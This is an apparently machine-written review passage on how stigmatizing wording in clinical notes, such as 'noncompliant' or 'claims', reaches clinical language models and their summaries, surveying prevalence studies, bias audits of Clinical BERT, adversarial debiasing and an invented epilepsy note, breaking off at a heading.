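# Stigmatizing language in summaries written by clinical language models: how it gets there, how it is detected and how it is reduced

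## Stigmatizing language in clinical notes and how notes reach a language model

Clinicians write notes about nearly every encounter with a patient, recording why the patient came in, what the examination and tests showed, what they think is going on and what they plan to do. Other clinicians rely on those notes, often before meeting the patient. Most of the text is plain description, but some of it is stigmatizing language, which is wording that casts blame or doubt on a patient or disparages them beyond what the clinical facts require.

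Hospitals now use large language models to summarize these notes. These programs learn patterns from large amounts of text and then generate new text roughly a word at a time. The summary may drop the earlier clinician's wording, soften it or repeat it. Carry-over is the reappearance of a stigmatizing term or judgment in the summary, and the source note is the clinician-written text it came from. Published figures for how much stigmatizing language notes contain, and therefore how much could carry over, differ by a factor of nearly a hundred.

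### Doubt, blame and maligning

*Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorts stigmatizing language into three types. Doubt questions whether the patient is telling the truth about symptoms or history. Blame attributes missed treatment or a bad outcome to the patient's own failings and omits the obstacles the patient faced. Maligning disparages the patient's character, often through a stereotype. The paper pairs stigmatizing wordings with neutral versions for an experiment on how language models make treatment decisions. Some of the pairs below are shortened ("ED" is the emergency department; diuretics are drugs that rid the body of excess fluid).

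| Type | Stigmatizing version | Neutral version |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt | "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'" | "still has 10/10 pain" |
| Doubt | "poor effort with range of motion testing" | "range of motion testing is limited by discomfort" |
| Blame | "noncompliant with his diuretics because of 'trouble' getting to the pharmacy" | cannot take his diuretics consistently, owing to difficulties getting to the pharmacy |
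| Maligning | "is narcotic dependent and in our ED frequently" | has 8 to 10 pain crises a year and typically needs opioid medication in the ED for them |
| Maligning | "based on a Google search, he has decided he has fibromyalgia" | thinks, after looking into it himself, that fibromyalgia is a possibility |

Both versions in the first pair give the pain score as ten out of ten, and the stigmatizing one expresses doubt only through its verb and quotation marks. The pharmacy example is odder because the stigmatizing version includes the patient's reason but casts doubt on it by putting "trouble" in quotation marks.

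Some pairs differ in their facts as well as their wording, though. The neutral version of "narcotic dependent" adds a count of pain crises. Another blame pair turns "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early" into "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed", which omits that the patient runs out early. A doctor deciding on a refill would probably want to know that. So even specialists rewriting single sentences by hand sometimes changed the clinical information when they removed the judgmental language.

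Stigmatizing language is hard to define. Himmelstein, Bates and Zhou (2022), in *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record*, concede that physicians may struggle to document care accurately without words such as "nonadherence", and that some diagnoses carry a stigma however respectfully a clinician phrases them. They also categorize stigmatizing language differently, as language that labels someone as other, assigns responsibility or invokes danger, as when a note calls a distressed patient "combative". The checklist for judging summaries in *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) is broader, and favors "patient with diabetes" over "diabetic patient". Few readers would hear doubt, blame or contempt in "diabetic patient", but a reviewer who follows that guidance strictly would mark it down.

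### Why the prevalence figures range from under 1% to 59%

Himmelstein and colleagues ran what they believed to be the first large count of stigmatizing language in admission notes, which clinicians write when a patient enters the hospital. They searched 48,651 notes from one academic medical center in 2018, using word lists drawn from published language guides on diabetes and substance use and from studies of pain. They found stigmatizing language in 1,197 notes (2.5%). Among patients with each condition, words from that condition's list appeared in 6.9% of notes for diabetes, 3.4% for substance use disorder and 0.7% for chronic pain.

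A year later, Weiner, Lo and colleagues (2023) reported much larger numbers in *The Incidence and Disparities in Use of Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Notes*. They found stigmatizing language in 18.4% of 546,309 notes from a large health system, and 61.6% of the patients had at least one such note. Rates varied widely by type of note. The Recovery Research Institute's *An innovative method to track stigmatizing language in addiction treatment clinical notes*, a detailed account of the study, gives rates of 2% for nursing notes, 15% for progress notes and 59% for the history and physical, the long write-up of a patient's background and examination. The range of 42.8% to 59.1% that later work quotes for history-and-physical notes, consultation notes and discharge summaries comes from this study. Every patient in the study had a substance-related diagnosis, so quoting the range without that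 restriction wrongly suggests that it applies to clinical notes in general.

The difference remains large when the comparison is restricted to patients with substance use disorder. Himmelstein and colleagues found stigmatizing language in 3.4% of admission notes, while Weiner and colleagues found it in 59% of history-and-physical notes. Both teams started from language guidance by the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, and both probably used notes from the same hospital system, Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts. The most likely explanation is how they treated the word "abuse". Himmelstein and colleagues counted it 3,478 times in their 6,197 notes on these patients, and "substance abuse" another 787 times, yet they flagged only 209 of the notes. If they had flagged every use, each flagged note would contain the word about twenty times on average. Either they left most uses of "abuse"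 unflagged or one of the figures is wrong.

Weiner and colleagues counted "drug abuse" and "alcohol abuse", and their most common matches were "abuse" and "substance abuse". Their software applied rules for context, so that "alcoholic" counted in "the patient is an alcoholic" but not in "alcoholic cirrhosis", and "user" counted only after the name of a drug. It still counted 635 mentions of Alcoholics Anonymous, and "substance abuse evaluation" where that phrase was apparently a template heading. "Abuse" was also an official diagnostic term until 2013, when psychiatry's diagnostic manual dropped it. It is hard to say how much of the 59% reflects a clinician's attitude and how much an old form or habit, though a reader of the note sees the same word either way.

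The lower rates come from searches that use few words or look for only one type of stigma. In *Identifying Patterns of Stigmatizing Language Use in the Safety Net*, Gogia, Li and colleagues (2026) searched 15 million notes from New York City's public hospitals for nine terms, including "belligerent", "hysterical" and "unpleasant". They excluded disease-specific vocabulary such as "substance abuse", and found matches in 0.6% of notes. In *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, Beach, Harrigian and colleagues (2025) searched 13 million notes from a health system in the mid-Atlantic states only for words that undermine a patient's credibility, such as "claims", "insists", "malingering" and "poor historian", and found them in 0.82% of notes.

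Beach and colleagues also trained a classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples, to discard innocent uses: "he insists he has stopped drinking" counts as doubt, while "he insists on being seen by a cardiologist" does not. They left out skeptical quotation marks because clinicians often quote patients without implying doubt. This reduces false alarms, but the count misses doubt conveyed by quotation marks, as in "still a 10". They call what they detected the tip of an iceberg, and they are probably right. *Physician Attitudes Embedded Within Electronic Medical Records* analyzed ordinary outpatient progress notes for attitude and found negative language at a rate of 18.0% for patients with serious mental illness and 11.7% for matched patients without it.

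Many of these studies rely at least partly on a lexicon, a fixed list of words and phrases that researchers treat as possible stigmatizing language, and these lists differ. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language Lexicons* (2025) compares four of them with a score that rises as two words sit closer together in a hierarchy of meanings. The average score was 1.52, while identical nouns score about 3.6. The differences probably come from the notes each team had and its research question. The lists also vary in length. A New York study used nine terms, while *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (2026), which compares AI-drafted notes with the versions clinicians finalized, used 251. A prevalence figure therefore means very little unless readers also know the word list, the patients and the type of note.

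### Whose notes contain it

Himmelstein and colleagues found stigmatizing language more often in notes about Black patients than in notes about White patients. The difference was 0.67 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 1.18), which is a relative increase of about 27% because the base rate was low. The difference was larger among patients with diabetes (2.11 points) and substance use disorder (2.16 points). Who wrote the note accounted for essentially none of the variation, so a few individual writers do not explain the difference.

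Beach and colleagues also report 29% higher odds of credibility-undermining language in notes about Black patients than in notes about White patients, after adjusting for insurance, diagnoses, department and other factors. The gap was wider for words about competence, such as "poor historian" (50% higher odds), than for words about honesty (16%). Notes about Asian patients had lower odds than notes about White patients. *Identifying stigmatizing language in clinical documentation* (Barcelona, Scharp and colleagues, 2024) reviews nine early studies. The largest gap among them is from Sun and colleagues (2022), who found 2.54 times the adjusted odds of a negative descriptor for Black patients at an academic center in Illinois.

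But the pattern is not universal. In Weiner and colleagues' data, 65% of Black and 63% of White patients had at least one stigmatizing note, and the difference was not significant after adjustment. In New York the crude rate was highest for White patients (4.7%), then Black patients (4.1%), with Hispanic patients at 2.1%. *Words Matter*, by Lee, Steinkamp and Airan Javia, reports differences by age and gender identity at the University of Pennsylvania but none by race. The words each study searched for may explain some of this variation. Beach and colleagues found that nearly every credibility term was more common in notes about Black patients, yet "drug seeking" and "narcotic seeking" were less common. But word choice can't explain all of the variation, because Sun's list and the New York list share several terms ("combative", "hysterical", "unpleasant") and still produced different results.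 The hospital and its patients presumably matter as well.

Stigmatizing language in patients' records often varies more with diagnosis and circumstances than with race. In New York, 15.9% of patients who had experienced homelessness and 15.3% of those with an alcohol or substance use disorder had at least one of the nine terms in their records, compared with 3.1% of patients overall.

### What the wording does to the people who read it

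*Effects of Stigmatizing Language on Trainees' Clinical Decision-Making in Substance Use Disorders* (Sheth, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial of 366 medical students from three Chicago-area schools. Each student read either a stigmatizing or a neutral description of a fictional patient in opioid withdrawal, then chose treatments in two multiple-choice questions. The 191 students who read the stigmatizing version chose less effective treatment plans for the withdrawal than those who read the neutral version (p = 0.027).

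The effect was small. Wording accounted for about 1.3% of the variation in the students' choices, and the students were making decisions about hypothetical patients. The result fits with earlier vignette experiments that Himmelstein and colleagues summarize. In those experiments, clinicians chose less aggressive pain treatment for a patient with sickle cell disease after reading stigmatizing language, and were less likely to recommend treatment for a "substance abuser" than for someone with a "substance use disorder". A small effect on each reader also matters more when many people read the same record over many years.

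Patients can now read their notes too. The 21st Century Cures Act, a US law whose rules on records took effect in April 2021, requires clinicians to offer them access. Himmelstein and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60% of patients with access had used it at least once. In one study that Barcelona and colleagues review, about one in ten of 22,959 patients had felt judged or offended by something in an outpatient note. Vanka (2025) held focus groups with 27 physicians, educators and patients, who developed ten guidelines for writing notes that patients will read. Wording that only colleagues used to see can now directly damage a patient's trust, as can the wording of a generated summary once it enters a record the patient can open.

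### Three ways a note reaches a model

The counts above concern notes that people wrote, and the experiments concern decisions that people made. A model can repeat a note's wording only if it receives the note, which can happen in three ways.

One is pretraining, the long initial stage in which a model learns from raw text. Given the words so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, so that the words people actually wrote become more probable. For a note with words $w_1, \dots, w_T$, the quantity that training pushes down is

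$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}).$$

Some models learn to fill in hidden words instead, but the principle is the same. The training text has no labels showing which words are fair. If clinicians often write "noncompliant" after "patient is", the model becomes more likely to produce that word, just as it does with "febrile". A clinical language model is one trained, or further trained, on this kind of text. One example is Clinical BERT, which was trained on hospital notes before Beach and colleagues adapted it to detect credibility language.

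Those notes came from MIMIC, a family of public datasets of hospital records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, with names and other identifying details removed. Much of this research uses MIMIC because privacy rules keep most other clinical text inside the hospital that produced it. The MIMIC-IV release contains 331,794 discharge summaries from 2008 to 2019.

Stigmatizing language is unevenly spread in this material too. *Application of CARE-SD text classifier tools* (2025) covers the older release, MIMIC-III, and counts stigmatizing labels and doubt markers (words that cast doubt on what the patient reports) in each patient's chart. Patients with post-traumatic stress disorder had 3.82 times the rate of stigmatizing labels, patients with obesity 1.98 times and patients with substance use disorder 1.87 times. There was no significant difference for patients with sickle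 cell disease or schizophrenia. The sickle cell result is surprising because researchers often use the disease as an example of a stigmatized condition. MIMIC-III ends in 2012, before the diagnostic manual dropped "abuse", so a model trained on it learns the older vocabulary as standard usage.

Fine-tuning is a shorter stage of training on examples of one particular task. For summarization, each example pairs a source note $x$ with a summary $y$ that a clinician wrote, and training pushes down

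$$-\sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The sum now typically covers only the words of the summary, with the note as context. Training therefore rewards the model for matching the clinician's summary, whether the clinician kept a word like "noncompliant" from the note or left it out. Discharge summaries are a natural choice for this training because hospitals already have them in bulk. They fall within Weiner and colleagues' 42.8% to 59.1% range, at least for patients with substance-related diagnoses.

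The remaining route is the prompt, the text that a user or software gives the model with a request. A note in the prompt affects only that one answer and leaves the model's weights unchanged. General models, which have no special training on clinical text, usually receive patient records this way. Yuksel (2025) describes such a system at a European university hospital, which put the open-weight model Qwen3-235B inside its records software. When a clinician asks a question, the system retrieves relevant patient data and documents and gives them to the model with the question, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation. In a pilot with 28 physicians, summarization, looking up information and drafting notes made up more than 70% of the use. After the pilot, 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations with the system over five months.

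Stigmatizing language can reach a single summary by more than one route, because a model trained on thousands of notes may also have a note in its prompt, so it is hard to tell where a given word came from. Reviewers using the 2025 checklist for judging summaries record separately whether the original note and the summary contain stigmatizing language. If both do, this suggests carry-over, though the reviewer still has to check that the same judgment appears in both. If only the summary does, the wording must have come from somewhere other than the note, which is called introduction.

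## What models learn from clinical notes about groups of patients

A model trained on clinical notes can give the same word different probabilities depending on the patient's group. Researchers can measure this without having the model write anything. They hide one word in a sentence from a note, change only the patient's stated group and compare the probabilities the model gives the hidden word. Most of the evidence below comes from word predictions, some from classifiers that predict diagnoses, and very little from summaries.

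### Filling in a blank

BERT, a language model from 2018, learns by filling in hidden words. It uses the text on both sides of a blank to give each candidate word a probability. In *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings*, Alsentzer, Murphy and colleagues (2019) made Clinical BERT by training BERT further on the roughly 2 million notes in MIMIC-III. They released one version trained on notes of every type and another trained only on discharge summaries.

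Suppose $S$ is a sentence with a blank, $w$ is a word that could fill it, $D$ is the patient's group and $D_0$ is a comparison group. The score is

$$\text{score}(w, D, S) = \log P(w \mid S, D) - \log P(w \mid S, D_0).$$

For example, a model might give "refused" a probability of 0.030 in the sentence "The black female patient ____ the evening medication" and 0.040 when the patient is a white male. With these invented numbers, the score is $\log 0.030 - \log 0.040 \approx -0.29$. Undoing the logarithm gives 0.75, so the word is 25% less likely for the Black woman. A positive score would mean the word is more likely for her, and zero would mean it is equally likely for both patients. Single sentences can give odd results, so researchers average over many.

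The method goes back to *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019), in which Kurita, Vyas and colleagues hid the group word instead. In "____ is a programmer", for example, they compared the probabilities of "he" and "she". Because "he" might just be a common way to start a sentence, they divided each probability by the one BERT gave when "programmer" was hidden too. They found significant associations in all five tests they ran, including one that pairs men with careers and women with family. An older method, which compares the numerical vectors that represent words, found none.

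Scores from only one list of traits can mislead. BERT associated 80.0% of a list of positive traits more strongly with "he" than with "she", but it did the same for 78.9% of a list of negative traits. Someone who tested only the negative traits might conclude that BERT is biased against men.

Hiding the descriptive word, as in the "refused" example, makes the correction for common group words unnecessary in principle. Bayes' rule gives

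$$\log \frac{P(D \mid w)}{P(D)} - \log \frac{P(D_0 \mid w)}{P(D_0)} = \log P(w \mid D) - \log P(w \mid D_0),$$

where every probability also depends on the rest of the sentence. The left side is Kurita and colleagues' corrected score and the right side is the simple one. BERT fills each blank separately, so its probabilities needn't obey the rule exactly, but the two versions measure much the same thing.

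### The "Hurtful Words" tests

In *Hurtful Words*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020) gave an early demonstration of such associations in medical models. They took SciBERT, a BERT model trained on scientific papers, and trained it further on the MIMIC-III notes. Their opening example describes a patient who "became belligerent and violent", followed by "sent to" and a blank. The model filled in "hospital" when the patient was "caucasian" or "white", and "prison" when the patient was "african", "african american" or "black".

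This result is striking, but it comes from a single sentence, and from SciBERT before any training on notes. It is evidence that a medical model can contain an ugly association, but not that the association came from clinical notes.

The gender tests isolate the effect of the notes because Zhang and colleagues ran them before and after the extra training. They compared the model's scores for male and female words in the blank of templates such as "this is a 45 yo ____ with a pmh of diabetes" ("pmh" is past medical history), using Kurita and colleagues' correction. Before training on notes, the scores differed significantly for two of eight topics. Afterwards they differed significantly for every topic except pain medication, and all seven differences favored male words.

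Zhang and colleagues attribute the shift to the training data, where most of these conditions appear more often in men's discharge notes. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model also leaned male for mental illness, even though women were 51.6% of the patients whose notes mentioned it. Hypertension is also hard to explain this way, because men's share of the patients with hypertension in their notes (55.8%) was close to their share of the study's largest prediction dataset (about 56%).

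In the notes on HIV, 64.6% of patients are male, so the odds that a patient is male are about 1.4 times those in the prediction dataset. The model scored male words at 0.616 and female words at −1.247, a male-to-female ratio of about six if the scores are natural logarithms. This suggests that the model exaggerated a real imbalance, though the evidence is rough because it compares counts of patients with averages over short templates. The tests covered diagnoses and treatments, and none measured words that blame or doubt a patient.

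Zhang and colleagues also checked whether such a model works equally well for different groups. They fed its internal representation of each patient's notes, along with age and severity scores, into classifiers for 57 tasks, such as predicting death in the hospital or identifying a diagnosis. Their main measure was recall, the share of patients with a condition whom the classifier correctly identifies. Recall differed significantly between men and women on 13 tasks and was higher for men on eight of them. For Hispanic patients, recall differed significantly on seven tasks and was lower on all seven. For Black patients, it differed significantly on five tasks and was lower on four of them.

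After a correction for multiple tests, all seven gaps for Hispanic patients remained, but the gender gaps fell to six and the gaps for Black patients to two. There were more gaps by insurance type than by any other attribute, and Medicare patients still had gaps on 35 tasks after the correction. Medicare mostly covers people over 65, so some of these gaps may reflect age and illness. The diagnoses treated as correct came from billing codes, which can be wrong or biased. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that separating true medical differences from unwanted bias is extremely difficult.

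### Training a model to hide the patient's group

Their attempted remedy was adversarial debiasing. A second network, the discriminator, reads the model's internal representation of a passage and tries to guess the patient's gender. The discriminator learns to guess better while the language model learns to make guessing harder. If $L_{\text{words}}$ is the language model's ordinary training loss and $L_{\text{guess}}$ is the discriminator's loss, the two networks pursue

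$$\min_{\text{model}} \; L_{\text{words}} - \lambda L_{\text{guess}}, \qquad \min_{\text{discriminator}} \; L_{\text{guess}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much weight hiding the group gets. Zhang and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$.

The method did little to reduce the gaps between men and women. The number of tasks with a significant recall gap fell from 13 to 9, but the number with a gap in how often the classifiers predicted a condition stayed at 25, and the number with a gap in how often they correctly ruled one out stayed at 20. When the team trained a similar model to hide ethnicity, the number of uncorrected recall gaps for Black patients rose from five to seven, though most now favored them. Accuracy on the medical tasks barely changed.

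A new classifier trained after the debiasing could also still recover gender, with an AUC of 0.87, down from 0.92. (AUC measures how well a classifier separates two groups, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) The language model had learned to defeat one particular discriminator, which Zhang and colleagues suspect was too weak for a model as large as BERT. They also doubt that ignoring the patient's group is the right goal for medicine, because a model that did so entirely would have to predict each condition equally often in every group, and real disease rates differ.

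### The audit of Clinical BERT

*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) comes closer to stigmatizing language. Soetan inserted eight descriptions of the patient into 98 sentences from MIMIC-III notes. The descriptions covered men and women in four racial groups, with white men as the comparison. In the template "Staff noted that the ____ patient appeared ____ throughout the morning shift", the description goes in the first blank and the model fills the second. The tested words include "agitated" and "refused", but also neutral ones such as "requested" and "presented".

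Soetan then compared the model's shifts with how often each word appears in notes about each racial group. By Soetan's count, 21 of 32 significant findings (65.6%) went in the opposite direction from the notes, including 12 of the 15 for Black patients. Soetan concludes that the bias is mostly "model-generated rather than data-inherited" and calls this amplification.

The table compares the significant word shifts with the word rates in the paper. Men and women of the same group share a row if they had the same result.

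| Word | Patients | Uses per 10,000 words of notes (group / White) | Model's probability, compared with white men | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| refused | Black women | 15.38 / 7.75 | lower | opposite |
| refused | Hispanic men | 12.50 / 7.75 | lower | opposite |
| requested | Black men and women | 8.46 / 4.49 | lower | opposite |
| requested | Asian women | 0.00 / 4.49 | higher | opposite |
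| declined | Black men and women | 8.46 / 5.96 | lower | opposite |
| agreed | Black men and women | 5.38 / 5.17 | lower | opposite |
| agitated | Black men and women | 4.62 / 4.38 | lower | opposite |
| agitated | Hispanic men | 4.17 / 4.38 | higher | opposite |
| agitated | Asian men | 0.00 / 4.38 | higher | opposite |
| confused | Hispanic men and women | 8.33 / 10.56 | lower | same |
| presented | Black women | 50.77 / 41.91 | higher | same |

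"Amplification" is an odd name for most of these rows. The usual definition comes from *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017), a study of image labeling. In its example, 66% of the people cooking in the training images are women, and the trained model labels 84% of people cooking as women, so the bias grows in the same direction. Soetan instead counts any reversal of direction as amplification. Notes about Black patients use "refused" about twice as often as notes about White patients, yet the model makes the word less likely for Black women. If "refused" is an unfavorable word, the model has weakened the association, or even reversed it.

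Soetan's other argument for calling this harmful is that the model describes Black patients as passive. For these patients, the probability falls for words of cooperation ("requested", "agreed") as well as resistance ("declined"), while "presented" rises for Black women. This could be harmful, and a lower probability of "agreed" doesn't benefit patients. But it is a different claim from saying that the model makes the bias in the notes worse.

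The count of 21 out of 32 is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the model's direction were unrelated to the notes, about 16 of 32 findings would disagree by chance, and a split at least as uneven as 21 to 11 would occur about 11% of the time. The paper also reports 17 significant findings in one place and 32 in another, and its appendix lists only 20 comparisons with the notes. Twelve of those cover four words for three racial groups, and most of them don't appear among the significant results.

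The table supports Soetan better if only the significant results are counted, since nine of those 11 rows run in the opposite direction from the notes. Chance would produce a split that uneven about 7% of the time. However, three of the nine depend on differences of about 0.25 uses per 10,000 words, and two more depend on a rate of zero for Asian patients.

Those zeros probably mean very little. Every published rate for Asian patients is a whole multiple of 4.76, and every rate for Hispanic patients is a whole multiple of 4.17. Samples of about 2,100 and 2,400 words would produce this pattern, because each use of a word would raise its rate by 4.76 or 4.17. MIMIC-III has about 2 million notes, so Soetan seems to have compared the model with a tiny part of its training text. An appendix also gives rates for "compliance" that reverse those in the main table.

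Some of the model results are fragile too. Judging by the reported statistics, the tests of "confused" used only five sentences and those of "agitated" nine. Soetan states that all 17 findings remained significant after a correction for multiple testing, but two of them have p-values of 0.050, which could remain significant only if every test included in the correction was significant. Other tests in the study were not. If the correction had covered every test in the study, probably three or four findings would remain, all showing lower probabilities of "requested" and "agreed" for Black patients.

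The model and the notes may also disagree for a simpler reason. Soetan's word rates cover notes about Black patients whether or not the text mentions race. Clinical BERT can learn to link "refused" to the word "black" only if both appear in the same training passage, and Alsentzer and colleagues limited those passages to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words). Clinicians who state a patient's race often do so in the opening line, as in "a 60-year-old black female presented with chest pain". A nurse's remark pages later that the patient refused a meal would be in a different passage. This would explain why "presented" becomes more likely after "black female" while "declined" becomes less likely, although nobody has tested this explanation. Soetan acknowledges that the word rates ignore context and that the inserted descriptions may be rare in real notes.

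The audit gives reasonable evidence that naming a patient's race and gender shifts Clinical BERT's predictions, but it doesn't establish that the model amplifies bias. Soetan's claim that rebalancing the training data is unlikely to be enough therefore needs other support.

### Race in notes that never mention it

Swapping "white" for "black" in a sentence tests only how a model responds to an explicit label. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) tested whether models could identify a patient's race without one. They deleted words that state race from nursing notes for 28,032 patients in MIMIC-III and 29,807 at Columbia University Medical Center in New York. At Columbia they also removed neighborhoods and other obvious clues to race. The best classifiers they trained to tell Black patients from White patients still reached an AUC of 0.83 on the MIMIC notes and 0.78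 on the Columbia notes.

Many of the clues to a patient's race were medical. Mentions of sickle cell disease and asthma pointed to Black patients, while "pale", "reddened" and "bruising" pointed to White patients. The words describing skin worried Adam and colleagues because bruising should be no less common in Black patients, so nurses may be missing it on darker skin.

Other clues were closer to stigmatizing language. "Difficult" appeared in the MIMIC notes of 27.9% of Black patients and 24.9% of White patients, and "demanding" appeared in the Columbia notes of 1.2% of Black patients and 0.5% of White patients. Some of the gap for "difficult" comes from uses that aren't stigmatizing, such as "difficult stick", which means a patient whose veins are hard to find, but "very difficult" was also more common for Black patients. Praise could also affect a model's guess about race. In one example,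 adding a line that called the patient's family "loving and caring" changed the guess from Black to White.

After Adam and colleagues removed the 25 words most predictive of each race from the MIMIC notes, models could still predict patients' race with an AUC of 0.73.

Adam and colleagues also asked 42 physicians to guess race from ten redacted notes, and the physicians were right 54% of the time. The team concludes that people reviewing a model couldn't tell whether it was relying on race. That may be true, but the comparison with the model is unfair to the physicians. The team chose four notes that the model had classified correctly, four that it had classified wrongly and two that it was unsure about, so the model would have scored about 50% on the same ten. The best classifiers also used all of a patient's notes, while the physicians saw one note per patient.

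To test whether hidden clues to a patient's race could affect care, Adam and colleagues ran a simulation with real notes from 4,028 patients and an invented treatment. They made the treatment less common for eligible Black patients, then trained a simple model to recommend it from notes with explicit mentions of race removed. A 10-point racial gap in the training decisions led to a gap of about 3 points in the recommendations, and a 30-point gap led to one of nearly 10. The simulation tested decisions about an artificial treatment, not the wording of summaries.

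### From filled blanks to summaries

A model that writes summaries has the source note as input, so how likely it is to write "refused" depends heavily on whether the clinician wrote it. The blank test uses an isolated sentence without a note, so it is more relevant to introduction, where a model adds a judgment that the note lacks, than to carry-over.

A shift in probability doesn't always change the text. If "refused" falls from 0.040 to 0.030 while "took" stays at 0.5, a model that always picks the most probable word writes "took" for both patients. The shift can change the word chosen when two words are nearly tied, or when the software draws words at random according to their probabilities. Kurita and colleagues checked whether their scores predict mistakes on another task, working out whom a pronoun refers to. BERT was more likely to fail to link "she" to anyone when the topic leaned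 male, but the correlation was only 0.207.

Results from Clinical BERT may not transfer to newer models either. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) compares how the patient's group affects opioid prescribing in text-generating models trained on healthcare text and in those trained on general web text. Models trained on healthcare text overprescribed for American Indian or Alaska Native patients and underprescribed for elderly ones, while models trained on web text showed other patterns. Such associations may also come from general training text. Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Care*, built a benchmark to trace links between diseases and demographic groups back to that text.

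The closest evidence on summaries comes from Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model, on MIMIC-IV to write the part of a discharge summary that recounts the hospital stay. They also applied adversarial debiasing to the vector that represents the model's state just before it starts writing. A simple classifier predicting the patient's race from that vector was right 23.0% of the time without debiasing and 20.3% with it. Guessing would be right 20% of the time, because the five racial categories were equally represented. As in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, race could still be predicted from elsewhere in the model. After debiasing, a classifier using the average of the model's states across the whole prompt was right about 32% of the time.

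Debiasing hardly changed the summaries themselves. Another classifier identified the patient's recorded race from the debiased model's summaries 29.9% of the time, compared with 30.6% for the same model without the extra training and 29.8% for summaries written by clinicians. The generated summaries therefore reveal about as much about race as the clinicians' own, though the clues could be diagnoses such as sickle cell disease as easily as stigmatizing language.

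## How stigmatizing terms pass from notes into a generated summary

No published study appears to have counted how often stigmatizing language in clinicians' notes reappears in generated discharge summaries or accounts of a hospital stay. The closest large study, from August 2026, searched the text that models write while reasoning about patient records. Most evaluations of summaries don't check for judgmental wording. The ways a term can get into a summary are easier to work out than how often it happens, and one short note can illustrate the main ones.

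### One note, four outcomes

Suppose a hospital doctor writes the following invented note about a patient who takes levetiracetam, a drug that prevents seizures.

> 46-year-old woman with epilepsy, brought in after a seizure at work. Noncompliant with levetiracetam. Ran out nine days ago because the city cut her bus route and she had no other way to get to the pharmacy. Claims she had not been drinking; blood alcohol zero. Levetiracetam level very low. Upset overnight after waiting 11 hours for a scan. Scan normal. Restarted levetiracetam at the same dose, no further seizures. Pharmacy will mail her tablets from now on.

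"Noncompliant" implies that the patient is at fault, and "claims" casts doubt on what she said about alcohol even though the blood test supports her account. A model that summarizes this note could do one or more of the following.

| Outcome | Possible wording in the summary | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| The term is copied | "Seizure in a patient noncompliant with levetiracetam" | The input |
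| The judgment stays in other words | "Seizure after she failed to take her medication as directed" | The input for the judgment, training for the phrase |
| The term is dropped | "Seizure after nine days without levetiracetam, because she could not get to the pharmacy" | Training, the clinicians' summaries used as examples, or an instruction |
| A new judgment is added | "Agitated and difficult with staff overnight" | Training, or the clinicians' summaries used as examples |

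A general model can copy "noncompliant" as easily as a clinical one, because models are likely to reuse a word that is already in the note and names something the summary has to mention. To check whether the word was copied, someone could delete it from the note, leave the rest unchanged and generate the summary several more times. If "noncompliant" disappears, it came from the note. If it keeps appearing, the model learned in training to produce it from the phrase "ran out nine days ago".

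Fine-tuning can make a model copy stigmatizing terms more often if clinicians usually kept them in the example summaries. Clinicians' text isn't a neutral standard. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, which studied visit notes rather than summaries, found a listed stigmatizing term in 24.0% of the sections clinicians had finalized, compared with 21.4% of the AI drafts they started from.

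Stigmatizing language is harder to trace when the model rewords the note. If a note calls a patient "noncompliant", the summary may say she "failed to take her medication as directed". The judgment that she is at fault comes from the note, but the model learned the phrase elsewhere, and a search for "noncompliant" wouldn't find it. Sometimes it isn't clear whether the summary still conveys a judgment, as when "claims she had not been drinking" becomes "denies alcohol use". Doctors routinely write "denies" and often intend no judgment, but a patient reading it may well feel accused. If the note records a negative test, "no alcohol use, confirmed by blood test" would be clearer and about as short.

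A summary can also drop the term, with or without keeping the facts behind it. The version in the table replaces the label with what happened. A summary that mentions only "seizure with a low levetiracetam level" is just as free of blame, but it leaves out the nine days without tablets, so the next doctor might conclude that the dose was too low and raise it. Possible reasons for dropping the term include a length limit, an instruction to use respectful language, example summaries in which clinicians left the word out, and the later training that makes many general models polite. A reader can't tell which applies from the summary alone.

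The fourth outcome is introduction, in which the model adds a judgment that the note doesn't contain. For example, the note mentions that the patient was upset after waiting 11 hours, and the summary calls her difficult. The model learned to associate upset patients with difficult ones during training. Fine-tuning on example summaries can also teach a model to add judgments. The clinician who writes a discharge summary has often met the patient, and may call her difficult even though none of the notes do. Fine-tuning on those notes and that summary rewards the model for producing a judgment that its input doesn't support.

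Even guidance written by experts can encourage stigmatizing language. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* includes a rubric with an example of good abstraction, which means drawing facts together instead of listing them. The patient in the example has an HbA1c of 9.2% (a high result on a test of average blood sugar), is prescribed metformin and reports not following dietary advice. The recommended summary is "poorly controlled diabetes due to suboptimal adherence to treatment and lifestyle changes". Nothing in those facts indicates that the patient missed any metformin. The dose may be too low, or the drug may not be enough on its own. "Suboptimal adherence" is gentler than "noncompliant", but it still blames the patient for a lapse in treatment that the record doesn't show. A developer who used the example in a prompt would be asking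 the model for similar summaries.

Researchers concerned about generated summaries often focus on what the model learned. *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* (2026), for example, warns that AI-generated notes and summaries inherently reflect the biases of the human-written text behind them. The paper doesn't measure this, and the claim fits judgments the model adds better than those it copies from the notes.

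### How shortening makes a label more prominent

Here is a 25-word summary of the invented note:

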